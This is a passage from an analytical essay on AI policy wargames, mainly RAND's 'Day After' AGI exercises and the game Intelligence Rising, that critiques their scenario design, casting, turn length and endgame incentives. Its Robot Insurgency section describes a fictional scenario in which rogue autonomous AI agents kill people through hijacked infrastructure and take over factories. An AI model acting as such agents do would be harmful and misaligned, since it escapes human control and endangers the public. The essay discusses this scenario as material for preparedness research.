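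RAND argues for the format on the grounds that AGI's effects are so uncertain that the government probably won't be able to deal with it mainly by making policy in advance. Policy is more likely to develop through crises, so officials need contingency plans. Girven, writing for the RAND team in October 2025, describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises still require some forecasting, because somebody has to choose which crises deserve preparation.

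During each session, notetakers record what participants ask for and what their discussion implies they need. RAND analysts then sort the notes into key issues, capabilities and "playbooks" (response plans). Some items on the final lists are therefore the analysts' interpretations, which participants may not have asked for directly.

By October 2025 the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. That is 13 or 14 players per two-hour session, in line with the format. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total at "hundreds".

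### What the groups asked for

RAND has published results for only some of these sessions. The table covers three AI scenarios from the series and a related set of exercises in Europe. Cyber Surprise is another scenario in the series.

| Scenario | Runs | Participants | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10 to 16 per run | China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months; then an American company claims to have it and asks for government support |
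| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 11 to 14 per run | A cyberattack of unknown origin kills 26 people; then it turns out that rogue AI agents did it |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 in total | A virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons |
| FlowGPT (Europe) | 3 | 15 to 20 per run | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks; then a similar model with few safeguards appears |

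In Two Moonshots, participants' advice depended on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that those who thought so wanted a more aggressive response, even if it bypassed the government's normal procedures. Participants who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to slow China down or speed up American companies. Those who worried mainly about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

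The participants' disagreement over whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage is informative because nobody knows the answer, so the designers could not have settled it. Their wish for a government able to check technical claims is less surprising, since they are asked to act on a company's claim in the second turn.

Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, found that participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, which could be expected from people who had just heard about a pandemic. The arguments behind their advice are more useful. Participants had to judge whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people most likely to misuse them.

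RAND Europe developed the European exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. RAND reports that they spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and so wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance. They also could not independently judge how dangerous FlowGPT was and had to rely on what its developer chose to reveal. The officials thought public funding and procurement could give governments leverage to obtain more information.

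The organisers wrote the central dilemma into the scenario. The fictional state had publicly backed FlowGPT's developer, so any action against the company meant admitting a mistake and harming a strategic asset. The second turn removed the leverage that the government had in the first. The new model was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it, and pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer contain the problem. An adjudicator who introduced such an event in response to a team's regulation might seem unfair, but here every group got the same event however it had treated the developer.

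### The missing culprit in Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency shows how much a prewritten scenario can determine an exercise's findings. In the first turn, somebody has taken control of autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. People have died in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. The organisers do not identify the attacker until a week later in the game, when participants learn that autonomous AI agents were responsible and have begun to take over factories around the world.

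Smith and colleagues list attribution, the ability to identify an attacker, first among their key takeaways. Participants said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for a forceful response, including moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI were responsible, the United States would need China's rapid help to lock down networks. Participants thought it would be very hard to mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

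The design nearly guarantees that participants will talk about attribution. The organisers don't reveal the culprit, and the first decision they list for the turn is how to deal with not knowing who did it. The 1995 exercises also led to the conclusion that the United States might not know who was attacking it, but they don't provide independent support. Molander and colleagues explain how they worked each of their main themes into the scenario, and one of those themes was the difficulty of identifying an attack.

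In RAND's account of the European sessions, criminals are exploiting a known model, and identifying the attacker is not among the main issues or the priorities for preparation. The officials and the crisis were different from those in Robot Insurgency, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the scenario had a lot to do with the prominence of attribution there.

The participants concluded that different culprits require incompatible responses. Outsiders can check this conclusion, for example by asking military planners whether a mobilisation near Taiwan rules out joint work on network security.

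A simple model, which is not RAND's, separates what the organisers decided from what the participants did. Suppose that either China or a rogue AI is responsible, and that *p* is the chance that it was China. The committee can confront China or cooperate with it. The right choice costs nothing and the wrong one costs 100 points. It can also take only steps that help in either case, at a cost of *c* points. Participants called such steps "no-regret" options, and their examples included hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Without attribution, the committee picks whichever of the three choices has the lowest expected cost, so knowing the culprit is worth

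min(100*p*, 100(1 − *p*), *c*).

If *p* is one half and the no-regret steps are useless, attribution is worth 50 points. If *p* is 90 per cent, it is worth at most 10. If the no-regret steps work well and *c* is 5, attribution is worth no more than 5 points for either value of *p*. The organisers influence *p* through the intelligence reports they write, and the participants judged that the wrong choice would be damaging. The exercise doesn't measure *c*, because the second turn is the same however well a group protects its networks. So it can't show whether the government should spend its next dollar on attribution or on stronger infrastructure.

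Participants in all four runs wanted to shut down systems that the attack might have infected, and doubted that the government could do it. The scenario may have encouraged this wish, because the synopsis of the first turn already has the government considering whether to shut down digital systems. In 1995, participants broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not work as a defence. Robots and self-driving cars may explain some of the difference, since it makes more sense to shut down a car that attacks people than a telephone network. The options given to participants may also explain some of it. In a 1973 paper described on the same wargaming blog, RAND scenario writer Peter deLeon warned that a menu of options can unintentionally favour some of them and discourage players from inventing others.

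Some other requests are harder to trace to the script. One group pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks needed to organise a response, so officials would need a separate way to communicate. Two groups discussed what civilians should do, but neither reached a consensus. Some participants wanted people to destroy dangerous machines, and others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

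Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which participants may identify the attacker quickly, or in which the country has better protected its infrastructure. If groups that know the culprit from the start still can't agree on a response, attribution was less of an obstacle than it seemed. RAND could also tell half the groups that China was responsible and half that an AI was, to test directly whether the culprit changes the advice as much as participants said it would.

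### Fixed events and generated events

Because every group faces the same events, RAND can count how many groups raise an issue. Smith and colleagues report whether an issue came up in all four runs, in two or in one, a precision that the study of Intelligence Rising mostly lacks. If a share *s* of comparable groups would raise an issue, the chance that four independent groups all raise it is *s*⁴, which is 1/16, or about 6 per cent, when *s* is one half. Four out of four is therefore fair evidence that most such groups would raise the issue when given this scenario, but we can infer very little from two out of four.

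The groups behind these counts did not all face exactly the same crisis, because Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. Molander and colleagues also kept revising theirs. RAND invited the participants, so "comparable groups" means groups that RAND would invite.

Writing the scenario beforehand makes the exercises comparable, but no opponent responds to the players' decisions. *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* notes that all the participants respond as one group, which removes strategic interaction and makes the format easier to run. The blog also quotes Schelling's requirement that a game have at least two separate centres of decision, neither of which knows everything the other is planning. He thought that only this arrangement could produce misperception, bargaining, dares and intimidation. Players representing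 the Treasury and the Pentagon can disagree in a simulated committee, but this does not meet Schelling's requirement because everyone in the room hears the disagreement.

In Robot Insurgency, a group that recommends mobilising near Taiwan learns in the second turn that its suspicion of China was wrong, but not what the mobilisation would have caused. In a seminar wargame, a Chinese team might have taken the move as preparation for war and refused to share data about the attack, and the AI agents could then have spread while the two governments watched each other. Participants in all four runs wanted a back channel to China for dealing with rogue AI, but nobody played China, so they could not find out whether it would answer or what it would ask for in return. Nobody played the AI either. It does not communicate, and participants who wanted to understand its motives had only the organisers'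 briefing.

The organisers could write several second turns and choose among them according to a group's first recommendation, so that the group sees one possible result of its own advice. If groups might confront China, cooperate with it or wait, the second turn would need three versions, and a third turn written the same way would need nine. The writers would still be inventing China's reaction, so this would not replace an opposing player. To have four groups see each version of the second turn, RAND would need at least 12 runs of the scenario, and more if most groups chose the same response.

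## Who is at the table and who is missing

RAND's Robot Insurgency had no Chinese team, so China's choices were missing from every run. Intelligence Rising has one, but Europeans or Americans usually play it and might make choices that China never would.

### How the cast shrank to four teams

The early free-form games behind Intelligence Rising had a much wider range of roles. Avin and colleagues tried out armies, diplomatic services, health ministries, robotics and weapons companies, universities, advocacy groups, the European Union and the United Nations. Their structured 2020 version had eight characters in four teams: the American president and defence secretary, their Chinese counterparts, and the chief executive and head of the AI laboratory at both Alphabet and Tencent. The online version kept these four teams.

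The designers chose the four teams partly to study how relations between the United States and China affect AI, how states deal with companies that AI has made very rich, and why an organisation would keep its research secret. A group studying how workers bargain over automation would have chosen different teams.

The other part is that teams with no hand in AI research or its regulation had little effect in the free-form games. That evidence can be circular, because the facilitator ruled on every action. Suppose a facilitator believes that unions can't slow an AI company down. A player calls a strike, and the facilitator rules that it delays the company by two weeks. The designers read in the notes that the union made little difference and drop it from the cast. Later runs contain no strikes, so the facilitator's belief is never tested.

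The designers' better argument for including so few actors is based on the AI industry itself. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that in 2019 a large share of the best researchers worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and that enormous computing costs have since concentrated power further. Start-ups such as Cohere and Stability AI had raised a great deal of money, but it was unclear whether they could keep up without larger partners like those OpenAI and Anthropic had found. The designers grant that other actors matter and recommend a full-scale wargame with many more of them where possible, though they suspect the difference would be marginal.

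These facts are good evidence about who can build advanced AI, but weaker evidence about who can delay it, ban it or change its use, because that takes different resources. A judge needs no computing power to stop a company from using somebody's data. The game's rules reflect this in the extra checks on American nationalisation, since courts there are strong enough to obstruct a president on a company's behalf. But no player can take Alphabet to court on behalf of the public.

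Taiwan has no team, although Chinese teams sometimes invaded it. The facilitator therefore decides whether the chip factories can resume production after an invasion. A Taiwanese player could have threatened to disable them first, which might have persuaded the Chinese team to get its chips some other way.

### The public as a number, a die roll or a player

Intelligence Rising represents the public only as quantities. The 2020 version used a number called "world chaos" for all kinds of global instability, including the risk that excitement about AI would distract states from inequality or climate change. The online version replaced it with a global stability score. The American team also faces an election every two turns, or four years of game time. The facilitator decides the result by rolling a die and considering factors such as unrest over unemployment, foreign interference and the state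 of the economy.

Suppose Northgate's newest model puts 200,000 call-centre workers out of a job. If the game represents the public with a stability score, the facilitator lowers it from 6 to 5. The Chinese team suffers as much as the American one, and nobody asks for anything in return. If the game represents the public with an election roll, the layoffs make it harder for the president to win, but voters can only act on the election turn, and Northgate loses nothing unless a new president acts against it. If a player represents the public, she can offer to accept the layoffs in return for a tax on Northgate's profits, or organise a boycott, and Northgate's players can try to talk her out of it.

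When a game represents the public with a score instead of a player, the public cannot bargain or change its mind, so the game reveals little about how people would respond to AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues nonetheless report that populations, like governments, are slow to adapt. AI decided an American presidential election in only a small number of their games, and then only near the end. Nobody played the voters in those elections, so the result reflects the facilitators' picture of voters, which may be accurate but comes from three people.

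Experts can misjudge the public systematically. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compares seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 American foreign-policy professionals and 13,687 members of the public. Across 24 questions, the professionals thought the public was more isolationist than it was. This doesn't show which way AI experts err about public opinion on AI, but it does suggest that an adjudicator should look at polls before ruling on what voters would do.

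Emergency planners have run into the same gap. War Room's *Wargaming for Catastrophe* reports that professionals who have rehearsed their technical response in games are "confused and frustrated" when politics and social pressure take over in a real emergency. The article calls for games that better represent public opinion and the media. An AI exercise for officials could fail in the same way if it prepares them to negotiate with Northgate and Beijing but not to deal with angry voters.

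However, a single player who represents the public has to speak for millions who disagree, and if that player gets as many actions as a government, the designers have probably given the public too much power. The designers could split the role between two players who want different things. An easier option would be to keep the same cast and check it by sending the record of a finished run to a judge, a union organiser and an official from an allied country. Each would mark the turns where they could have intervened and say how. If their moves would often have changed the next turn, the cast was too small.

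### Who has played Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran 21 of their 43 games in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States, six in continental Europe, one in Singapore and eight entirely online. Five were at conferences of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and in which many people worry about AI. The other 38 were for groups that already existed:

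| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| University course | 7 |
| Think tank or non-governmental organisation | 7 |
| Student group | 6 |
| Training course outside universities | 6 |
| AI company | 4 |
| Academic group | 3 |
| Insurance company | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

Half of these 38 games were for students or people on training courses. The list has no category for governments, although government roles make up half the teams. The conference games had 20 to 60 participants each, compared with the usual 8 to 12 elsewhere. By a rough calculation, between a fifth and a half of all players took part at an effective altruism conference.

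Players' backgrounds affected what they did. Those with technical training concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to regulation and markets. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. The facilitators acknowledge that this could reflect the players' own opinions or a cynical attempt to gain soft power.

The players' opinions did not determine everything, however. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered a team about to deploy radically transformative AI the chance to delay. No team ever delayed because of an imminent safety concern, although many of the players knew a lot about AI risk. Their roles seem to have overridden their own views, as role-play is meant to do. Avin and colleagues cite a 1961 experiment in which people given the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on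 their assigned role. The rules also encouraged teams to deploy, since safe deployment wins the game, so we can't tell how much of this behaviour came from players imagining themselves as chief executives and how much from wanting to win.

### China and the two American parties

The facilitators found that players from Europe and the United States were much more comfortable as Western actors than as China or a Chinese company. They add that confident players were not necessarily accurate. Players knew roughly what an American president wants and can do, but many knew little about running a technology company. Even American citizens found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

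Yet two of the study's political findings depend on these portrayals. One is that China acts "relatively rationally and consistently" to reduce the risk of catastrophe and is typically more responsible and predictable than the United States. The other is that American elections that replace a Democratic president with a Republican usually damage trust and agreements, and "tend to end badly for the world".

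Gruetzemacher and colleagues list no game mechanic beside the finding about China, but the election rule produces some of it. A game lasts four to six turns, so one or two elections happen early enough to affect later play. If each of two elections changes the party in power with probability *r*, the same party stays in office throughout with probability

(1 − *r*)²,

which is 25 per cent when *r* is one half. The study mentions no similar roll for the Chinese team, whose leadership can stay the same from the first turn to the last. Some of this difference is real, because China has no competitive national elections. But Chinese leaders also quarrel, purge ministers and reverse policies, and these things happen in the game only if a player thinks of them.

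A player who doesn't know much about Chinese politics is unlikely to think of the domestic pressures on China's president. Someone who follows American news can play a US president distracted by a hostile Senate, but as China's president the same person may just work out the best policy. If that person also worries about AI, the Chinese government in the game will assign its researchers to safety and stick to the plan. Its consistency would then come from the player's lack of knowledge. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the facilitators' remark that their players were less at ease in the role. The same lack of knowledge would make almost any unfamiliar government look rational.

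The finding about Republicans has a different weakness. Joe Biden was president for all but the first few months of the period in which the games took place. If most runs opened with the president then in office, the first change of party was nearly always from a Democrat to a Republican. The disruption could therefore come from any change of party in the middle of a game, whichever party takes over. The facilitators also noticed that players portrayed Republican presidents in widely varying ways, which they took as a sign of real uncertainty and further evidence that American political stability matters. The variation may also arise because players are bad at switching parties, a problem the same study reports a few pages later.

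When the facilitators explained why they had become more willing to accept a Chinese lead in AI, one of the things they described was the Chinese team's attention to safety. Their conclusion may be right for other reasons, such as the danger of a war to prevent such a lead, but Western players' portrayal of careful Chinese leaders is little reason to trust real ones.

Real country names can make the problem worse. *Wargames as Data* (2023) argues that players tend to fall into caricature when a scenario resembles the real world. It gives the example of the International Crisis War Game, in which experts on nuclear weapons and cyber operations spend three hours as members of a national security cabinet. The countries and the map are fictional, though players get detailed information about them, and the adversary's behaviour follows a script. Inventing countries would have a serious drawback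 in a game about AI, because players would lose what they know about chip factories and the American Congress.

Designers could still use invented names as a test. Some groups would play the usual game, and others would play Country A, which holds elections, against Country B, which doesn't. If Country B is also more consistent, the rules probably explain the finding about China. If it isn't, the name "China" made players behave differently, and the designers could then ask specialists on Chinese politics to play China and see whether it is still more consistent.

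### Whether the kind of player matters

*Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends wargames partly because officials and other experienced people can play them, and such players resemble actual decision-makers more closely than typical survey respondents do. In *Article Review 157*, a largely favourable review, Tecott (2022) replies that a game can be more lifelike than a survey and still not be lifelike enough, since a player who orders an attack on a city knows that nobody will die. She also agrees with the paper that adversaries are hard to represent, and experience in Washington doesn't make an American official a realistic substitute for a Chinese one.

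Some evidence comes from experiments that give officials and other people the same problem. In *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) gave a counterterrorism decision to a group of military officers and to students at an American public university. More than a third of the students recommended doing nothing, while more than 90 per cent of the officers recommended doing something. The officers were also more willing to settle for a good enough option, while the students looked more for the best one.

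Group play could widen a gap like this. Suppose that one student in three and one officer in ten would choose to do nothing, and that three people form a team and vote. If they don't influence one another, the team does nothing with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³,

where *p* is the chance that one member prefers it. That gives 26 per cent for a team of students and about 3 per cent for a team of officers. Real teams argue before they vote, so the numbers are only an illustration, but a game full of students could produce a much more passive government than a game full of officers.

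That experiment may be unusual, and a wider review seems at first to contradict it. Joshua Kertzer's 2022 review collected 26 studies in which researchers ran each study's experiment on both political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and officers, and ordinary people. They varied a detail of the scenario and measured how much the answers changed. Of the 162 effects Kertzer compared, only 19 (about 12 per cent) differed significantly between the two groups after a correction for the number of comparisons.

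Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the general pattern, with caveats. When they removed 23 effects that were placebos or had little to do with politics, and combined similar ones, the share that differed between elites and the public rose to 23 per cent. More importantly, most of the changes had no clear effect on either group, and two groups that both ignore a change will look alike. The groups differed on 43 per cent of the 28 effects that were clear among the public, and on 63 per cent of the 30 that were clear among elites. These two percentages probably overstate the gap, because selecting effects that look large in one group favours those that chance has exaggerated there.

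Guntermann and Lenz also compared the answers of people who had seen no experimental change, and here the two groups agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.87. Options popular with one group therefore tended to be popular with the other, but the groups could still differ widely on a particular decision, such as whether to respond to a terrorist threat. *How to make elite experiments work in International Relations*, a guide for researchers, reports that experiments on other people do not consistently predict what elites decide.

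For AI games, the evidence supports using students to find out which arguments and options come up, but not to estimate how often a government would choose one of them. Almost all of this evidence comes from people answering alone, though, and a game adds opponents, time pressure and teammates. Mintz and colleagues suggest that students could also represent the public instead of elites. They could then play the public role that Intelligence Rising lacks, although students are younger and better educated than the public as a whole.

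Organisers could collect better evidence with little effort by recording who their players are. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compares national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, the experts answered questions about their expertise, age, gender and education. This lets researchers check whether any of these go with more aggressive choices. The paper acknowledges that its sample of players, too, was skewed towards the United States.

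Expertise is harder to judge when the game is about something that doesn't exist yet. *Wargame players dont know that they dont know* (2019), a set of slides from the Naval Postgraduate School's website, warns that the more novel a concept is, the fewer experts on it there are, and that games then fill up with people who wrongly believe they are experts. An experienced diplomat knows how treaties work and a machine-learning researcher knows how models train, but neither has negotiated over a radically transformative AI. The slides recommend that organisers send players the relevant documents at registration, ask them to rate their own knowledge and consider testing it online. They also suggest having the same core players game the same few concepts repeatedly. That would give an AI game's players some experience of its subject, but organisers would hear from fewer people.

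## Turn length, compressed time and how games end

Players can act only when a turn comes, so turn length limits what even a well-chosen cast can do. Turns in AI games cover from about a week to two years. According to Avin and colleagues, the early free-form games behind Intelligence Rising had four to eight turns of one or two years each, so they covered 4 to 16 years. Later versions used two-year turns. Adler describes rounds of a few months in the AI Futures Project's exercise, and about a week passes between the two turns of RAND's Robot Insurgency.

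The table's last column uses an estimate from *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a turn of *t* months contains *t*/4 doublings.

| Game | One turn covers | Game time per minute of play | Growth in task length per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, later version | 2 years | about 24 days | 64-fold |
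| AI Futures Project's exercise, Montréal session | 1 to 3 months | 1 to 3 days | 1.2- to 1.7-fold |
| Robot Insurgency | about 1 week | about 3 hours | 1.04-fold |

### What fits inside a turn

A week suits questions about an emergency. Smith and colleagues report that in all four runs of Robot Insurgency, participants wanted to know what further attacks might come in the next few days, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive responses. Players would be unlikely to ask that at the start of a two-year turn. The participants also expected their emergency measures to have large economic and social effects, and asked for more detail about them. The exercise stops before such effects could appear, so it can't show whether a shutdown would do more harm than the attack.

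RAND set the crisis only 12 to 18 months ahead because AI improves so quickly, yet participants assume that technology has hardly changed by then. On Anthropic's estimate, that period covers 3 to 4.5 doublings, an 8- to 23-fold change. The script of Robot Insurgency gives the attackers the benefit of that progress, with agents that can take over factories, but the defenders mostly have present-day tools. The government may therefore look more helpless than it would be.

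Turns of one to three months suit bargaining between rivals whose AI improves while they talk. The Optimal China run began about nine months before superintelligence, enough time for three to nine such turns. In Intelligence Rising, those nine months would take up less than half a turn, and China's search for a deal might be reduced to one action and one ruling. Even monthly turns compress what the AI does. Adler's AI character grew more capable every round, but he had only half an hour to work out what it would do with several months.

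Two-year turns leave time to pass a law or build a chip factory, but they lose the order of events within each turn. Suppose Northgate releases a medical model in March 2029, a hospital reports dangerous errors in June, the Senate holds hearings in September and Northgate withdraws the model in December. All of this happens between one set of decisions and the next. The facilitator may mention these events in her summary, but no player gets to decide how to respond to the hospital's report.

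Wrong dates also matter more than they seem to, because a two-year delay equals a full turn of research for every American company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that their games had assumed chip production in Arizona by 2026 or 2027, but the expected date had slipped to 2028. They acknowledge that losing Taiwan's factories could therefore be worse than their games suggested.

### One government act a year

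The team takes two policy actions in each two-year turn, or one a year, while Anthropic estimates that the length of task AI can do grows eightfold each year. The team chooses both actions before it sees the result of either, so it can react to events only once every two years. If AI can do an eight-hour task when a turn begins, it can do one of about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work, by the end. A rule that suits the AI of January 2029 may therefore be useless by December 2030. By the end of the next turn, AI can do a task that would take about 16 years of full-time work.

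Players have little time to think ahead. In the first round, the slides in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures* give a team ten minutes to get into character, agree on a strategy, choose two actions and assign its researchers, with each minute representing more than two months of game time.

Even a government player who always chose the best policy would therefore answer some events almost two years late. Waiting also makes the problem harder, because companies gain money and soft power as the game goes on. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this is how American companies usually escape a forced takeover by the government.

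The arithmetic explains only part of the finding that governments react too slowly. Companies play turns of the same length and get the same two policy actions, but their talent does research without using up an action, whereas every new law uses one. In one respect the long turn even makes governments look faster than they are, since a single action can be an entire law, proposed, passed and in force before anyone moves again. The number of actions also can't explain why some players spent them on data governance so late in the game, since a government that can act only once a year has more reason to start with the biggest danger.

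The 64-fold figure also depends on a trend that may not last. If doubling took seven months instead of four, a two-year turn would bring a roughly 11-fold change, but the reaction time would still be two years.

An organiser could separate the effect of turn length from that of the players' choices by using one-year turns, each with one policy action and half the usual research dice. Governments would take the same number of policy actions per game year as before, and research would move at about the same pace, but everybody could react twice as often. If government players still dealt with advanced AI too late, the long wait between turns would not be the main reason. But twelve game years would take six hours to play instead of three.

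### Elections on a two-year clock

The American team faces an election every second turn, so it gets four policy actions per presidential term. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that the team was preoccupied with elections much of the time, and that in the turn before a vote it might use its actions only to keep its party in power. That would leave two actions for everything else in the four-year term. After a change of party, the new president often abandons the previous strategy, and the change can be sharper late in the game if AI has become a major political issue.

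Real presidents can campaign while their agencies carry on writing safety standards. In the game, a campaign and a safety standard compete for the same two actions, so the action limit exaggerates how much an election distracts a government. The same people seem to play the new president after an election, so losing does them very little harm under the rules. They campaigned anyway, which suggests that they took the role seriously, although a scheduled die roll would also have reminded them to campaign.

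A game with shorter turns may end before the US election in November 2028. Six turns of one to three months each, starting in April 2027, end by October 2028 at the latest. A run that starts in January 2028, like the one in Montréal, could reach the election if its turns are long enough. Robot Insurgency covers a week and has no election. An organiser who used only the shorter formats would learn little about the disruption that Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider so important.

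### Why the designers made AI advance so fast

The designers of Intelligence Rising sped up AI progress partly to surprise players and partly to keep the politics familiar. Avin and colleagues doubted that they could run a realistic role-play set in the political world of 2050 or 2100, so they put the technology into a near future where players could use what they knew about today's governments and companies. They also argued that role-play works best when effects are large and uncertain, and that decision-makers need to prepare if AI with such effects is only decades away. They conceded that the fast timeline would appeal less to some people, and they were exploring versions with less dramatic changes.

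The parties and alliances in a game are plausible only for the first few turns. CSER says that games frequently span ten to fourteen years, so players end up running countries in the mid-2030s with the politics that existed when they started playing. The timeline is also too short to include changes that take a generation, such as shifts in what people study or how voters think about machines.

The designers later found the accelerated tree more accurate than their own estimates, but they write that rapid progress was still hard to accept emotionally. Although their game included a boom in AI products, the release of ChatGPT in 2022 caught them unprepared. They were then able to revise their views and redirect their work. Since the designers were surprised even after watching fast progress in dozens of sessions, four hours of play probably won't prepare a minister for it, though it may make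 the idea easier to discuss.

In the free-form games, the end condition also affected the pace. According to CSER, a game typically continued until radically transformative AI emerged. Almost every completed run therefore contains such an AI, and nobody can use these runs to estimate whether or when it will arrive. A facilitator with only one afternoon also had a practical reason to let it emerge before the session ended.

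### The last turn

Players of the online version know from the slides that the game lasts four to six rounds. A team can win by holding a lead in one of the four scores for a full turn, so a lead gained in the last turn comes too late. A team in that position can win only with a safe transformative technology.

Game theory offers a more general reason to expect a rush. Suppose Northgate and a Chinese rival each decide every turn whether to be careful or to rush. If both are careful, each gets 3 points, and if both rush, each gets 1. If only one rushes, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the last turn, rushing is better whatever the rival does, because 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0, and the rival has no later turn in which to retaliate. Both therefore rush. Since being careful in the turn before can't change that, they rush then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. This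 argument, called backward induction, implies that players never cooperate in such a game if they know when it will end.

Players of Intelligence Rising do cooperate in earlier turns, so the argument proves too much. It requires each team to be certain that the other will follow the reasoning to the end. Suppose instead that Northgate sees a chance *r* that its rival will stay careful until somebody breaks the agreement, and believes that otherwise the rival will always rush. With *k* turns left, including the present one, Northgate can rush from now on or stay careful until the last turn and rush then. Against a rival that keeps its word, waiting gains 2(*k* − 1) points. Against one that rushes, waiting loses 1 point, because Northgate is cheated once and then rushes too. Waiting is therefore better when

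*r* > 1/(2*k* − 1).

With six turns left, a 10 per cent chance that its rival is trustworthy is enough to keep Northgate from rushing. With two turns left, the chance must be more than one in three, and in the last turn Northgate rushes however much it trusts the other side. The points are invented, but the facilitators saw something similar when AI companies spent a lot of time convincing everyone that safety mattered and then cut corners in the endgame. Gruetzemacher and colleagues put this down to the race between companies, and a known last turn would make such a race worse.

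Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that strong safety efforts frequently failed in the endgame because a state that was behind started a conflict. Its players feared that the winner's AI would impose the winner's values for good. Gruetzemacher and colleagues expect real governments to feel the same unless a treaty already protects their autonomy. They may be right, but ending the game makes such an attack too easy. A team that starts a war on the last turn, in 2035, never has to fight it in the years that follow. And a team that is sure to lose has no reason to avoid risking a disaster if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a defeat for everyone.

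### Several systems and several safety rolls

Several teams often reach radically transformative AI on the last turn, and a single unsafe system makes everyone lose. If the facilitator rolls separately for each system and each has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that all are safe is 70 per cent for one system, 49 per cent for two and 34 per cent for three. With three systems, each would need an 89 per cent chance of being safe for the chance that all are safe to be 70 per cent.

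Multiplying the chances like this assumes that the systems fail independently. Teams that relied on the same published safety research might well succeed or fail together. If they always did, one roll would decide for all of them and the chance would stay at 70 per cent. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues give reasons to expect teams' results to differ. Some safety research stays secret, and a team may lack the skill or time to adapt somebody else's methods to its own system. The true figure for three systems would then lie between 34 and 70 per cent.

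It could also be higher if a safe system helped to contain an unsafe one. A company that finished 18 months early might use its AI to find flaws in a rival's, or to persuade the rival to wait. When the facilitator resolves both projects at once, that head start disappears. Many grim endings may therefore result from the turn length and the number of rolls. The facilitators' conclusion that safety research needs coordination before the last moment is stronger, because better shared methods would help whether the systems fail separately or together.

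### Why no team delayed deployment

In almost all the games, the facilitator offered the deploying team a delay, but imminent safety concerns never led a team to take it. The facilitators often had to rely on memory, but they would probably have remembered even one such delay, so this claim is firmer than their reports of what "often" happened. If 40 teams had chosen independently, each with a 7 per cent chance of delaying for this reason, at least one would have done so about 95 per cent of the time.

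Some groups agreed to pause before anyone reached the top of the tree, so players were not simply unwilling to slow down. The rules make pausing a much easier decision at that stage. Several turns remain, so each team has something to gain from keeping the agreement, and no one is giving up a victory within reach. A company that stops basic research can still put its talent into products, which raise its budget score and bring it closer to another way of winning. Its rivals can also promise to pause at the same time.

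At deployment, one team has to hold back alone while a safe system would win it the game. A small calculation shows how much the last turn matters. Let a win be worth 1, a loss for everyone −1 and any other ending 0. A team whose system is safe with probability 0.7 gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average by deploying. Suppose one more turn of safety work would raise the probability to 0.9, making deployment worth 0.8. Meanwhile there is a chance *q* that a rival deploys first, with a system that is safe with probability 0.7, which is worth −0.3 to the team that waited. Waiting is then worth

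0.8(1 − *q*) − 0.3*q* = 0.8 − 1.1*q*,

and it beats 0.4 if *q* is below about 36 per cent. So a team with a turn to spare and slow rivals should wait. In the last turn, waiting is worth 0 at best, so the team should deploy any system that is more likely than not to be safe.

A player who thought a catastrophe ten times as bad as a victory was good would need to be 91 per cent sure that their system was safe before deploying it in the last turn. Real leaders might want to be even surer. Players always deployed, which suggests that they either believed their systems were quite safe or treated a catastrophe as merely losing a game.

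The facilitator also asked the question only of teams that had spent the session getting to the top of the tree. More cautious teams may have paused earlier or moved their researchers to safety work, which would have made them less likely to face the choice.

The two-year turn may matter as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks that summer, which is about a fiftieth of a turn in Intelligence Rising. If the shortest delay a team can choose is a whole turn, we can't tell from the record whether the team would have spent a month on extra tests. The facilitator could easily fix this by offering delays of one month, six months or two years, and adjusting the odds of safety and of a rival's arrival to match the delay.

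### Other clocks and other endings

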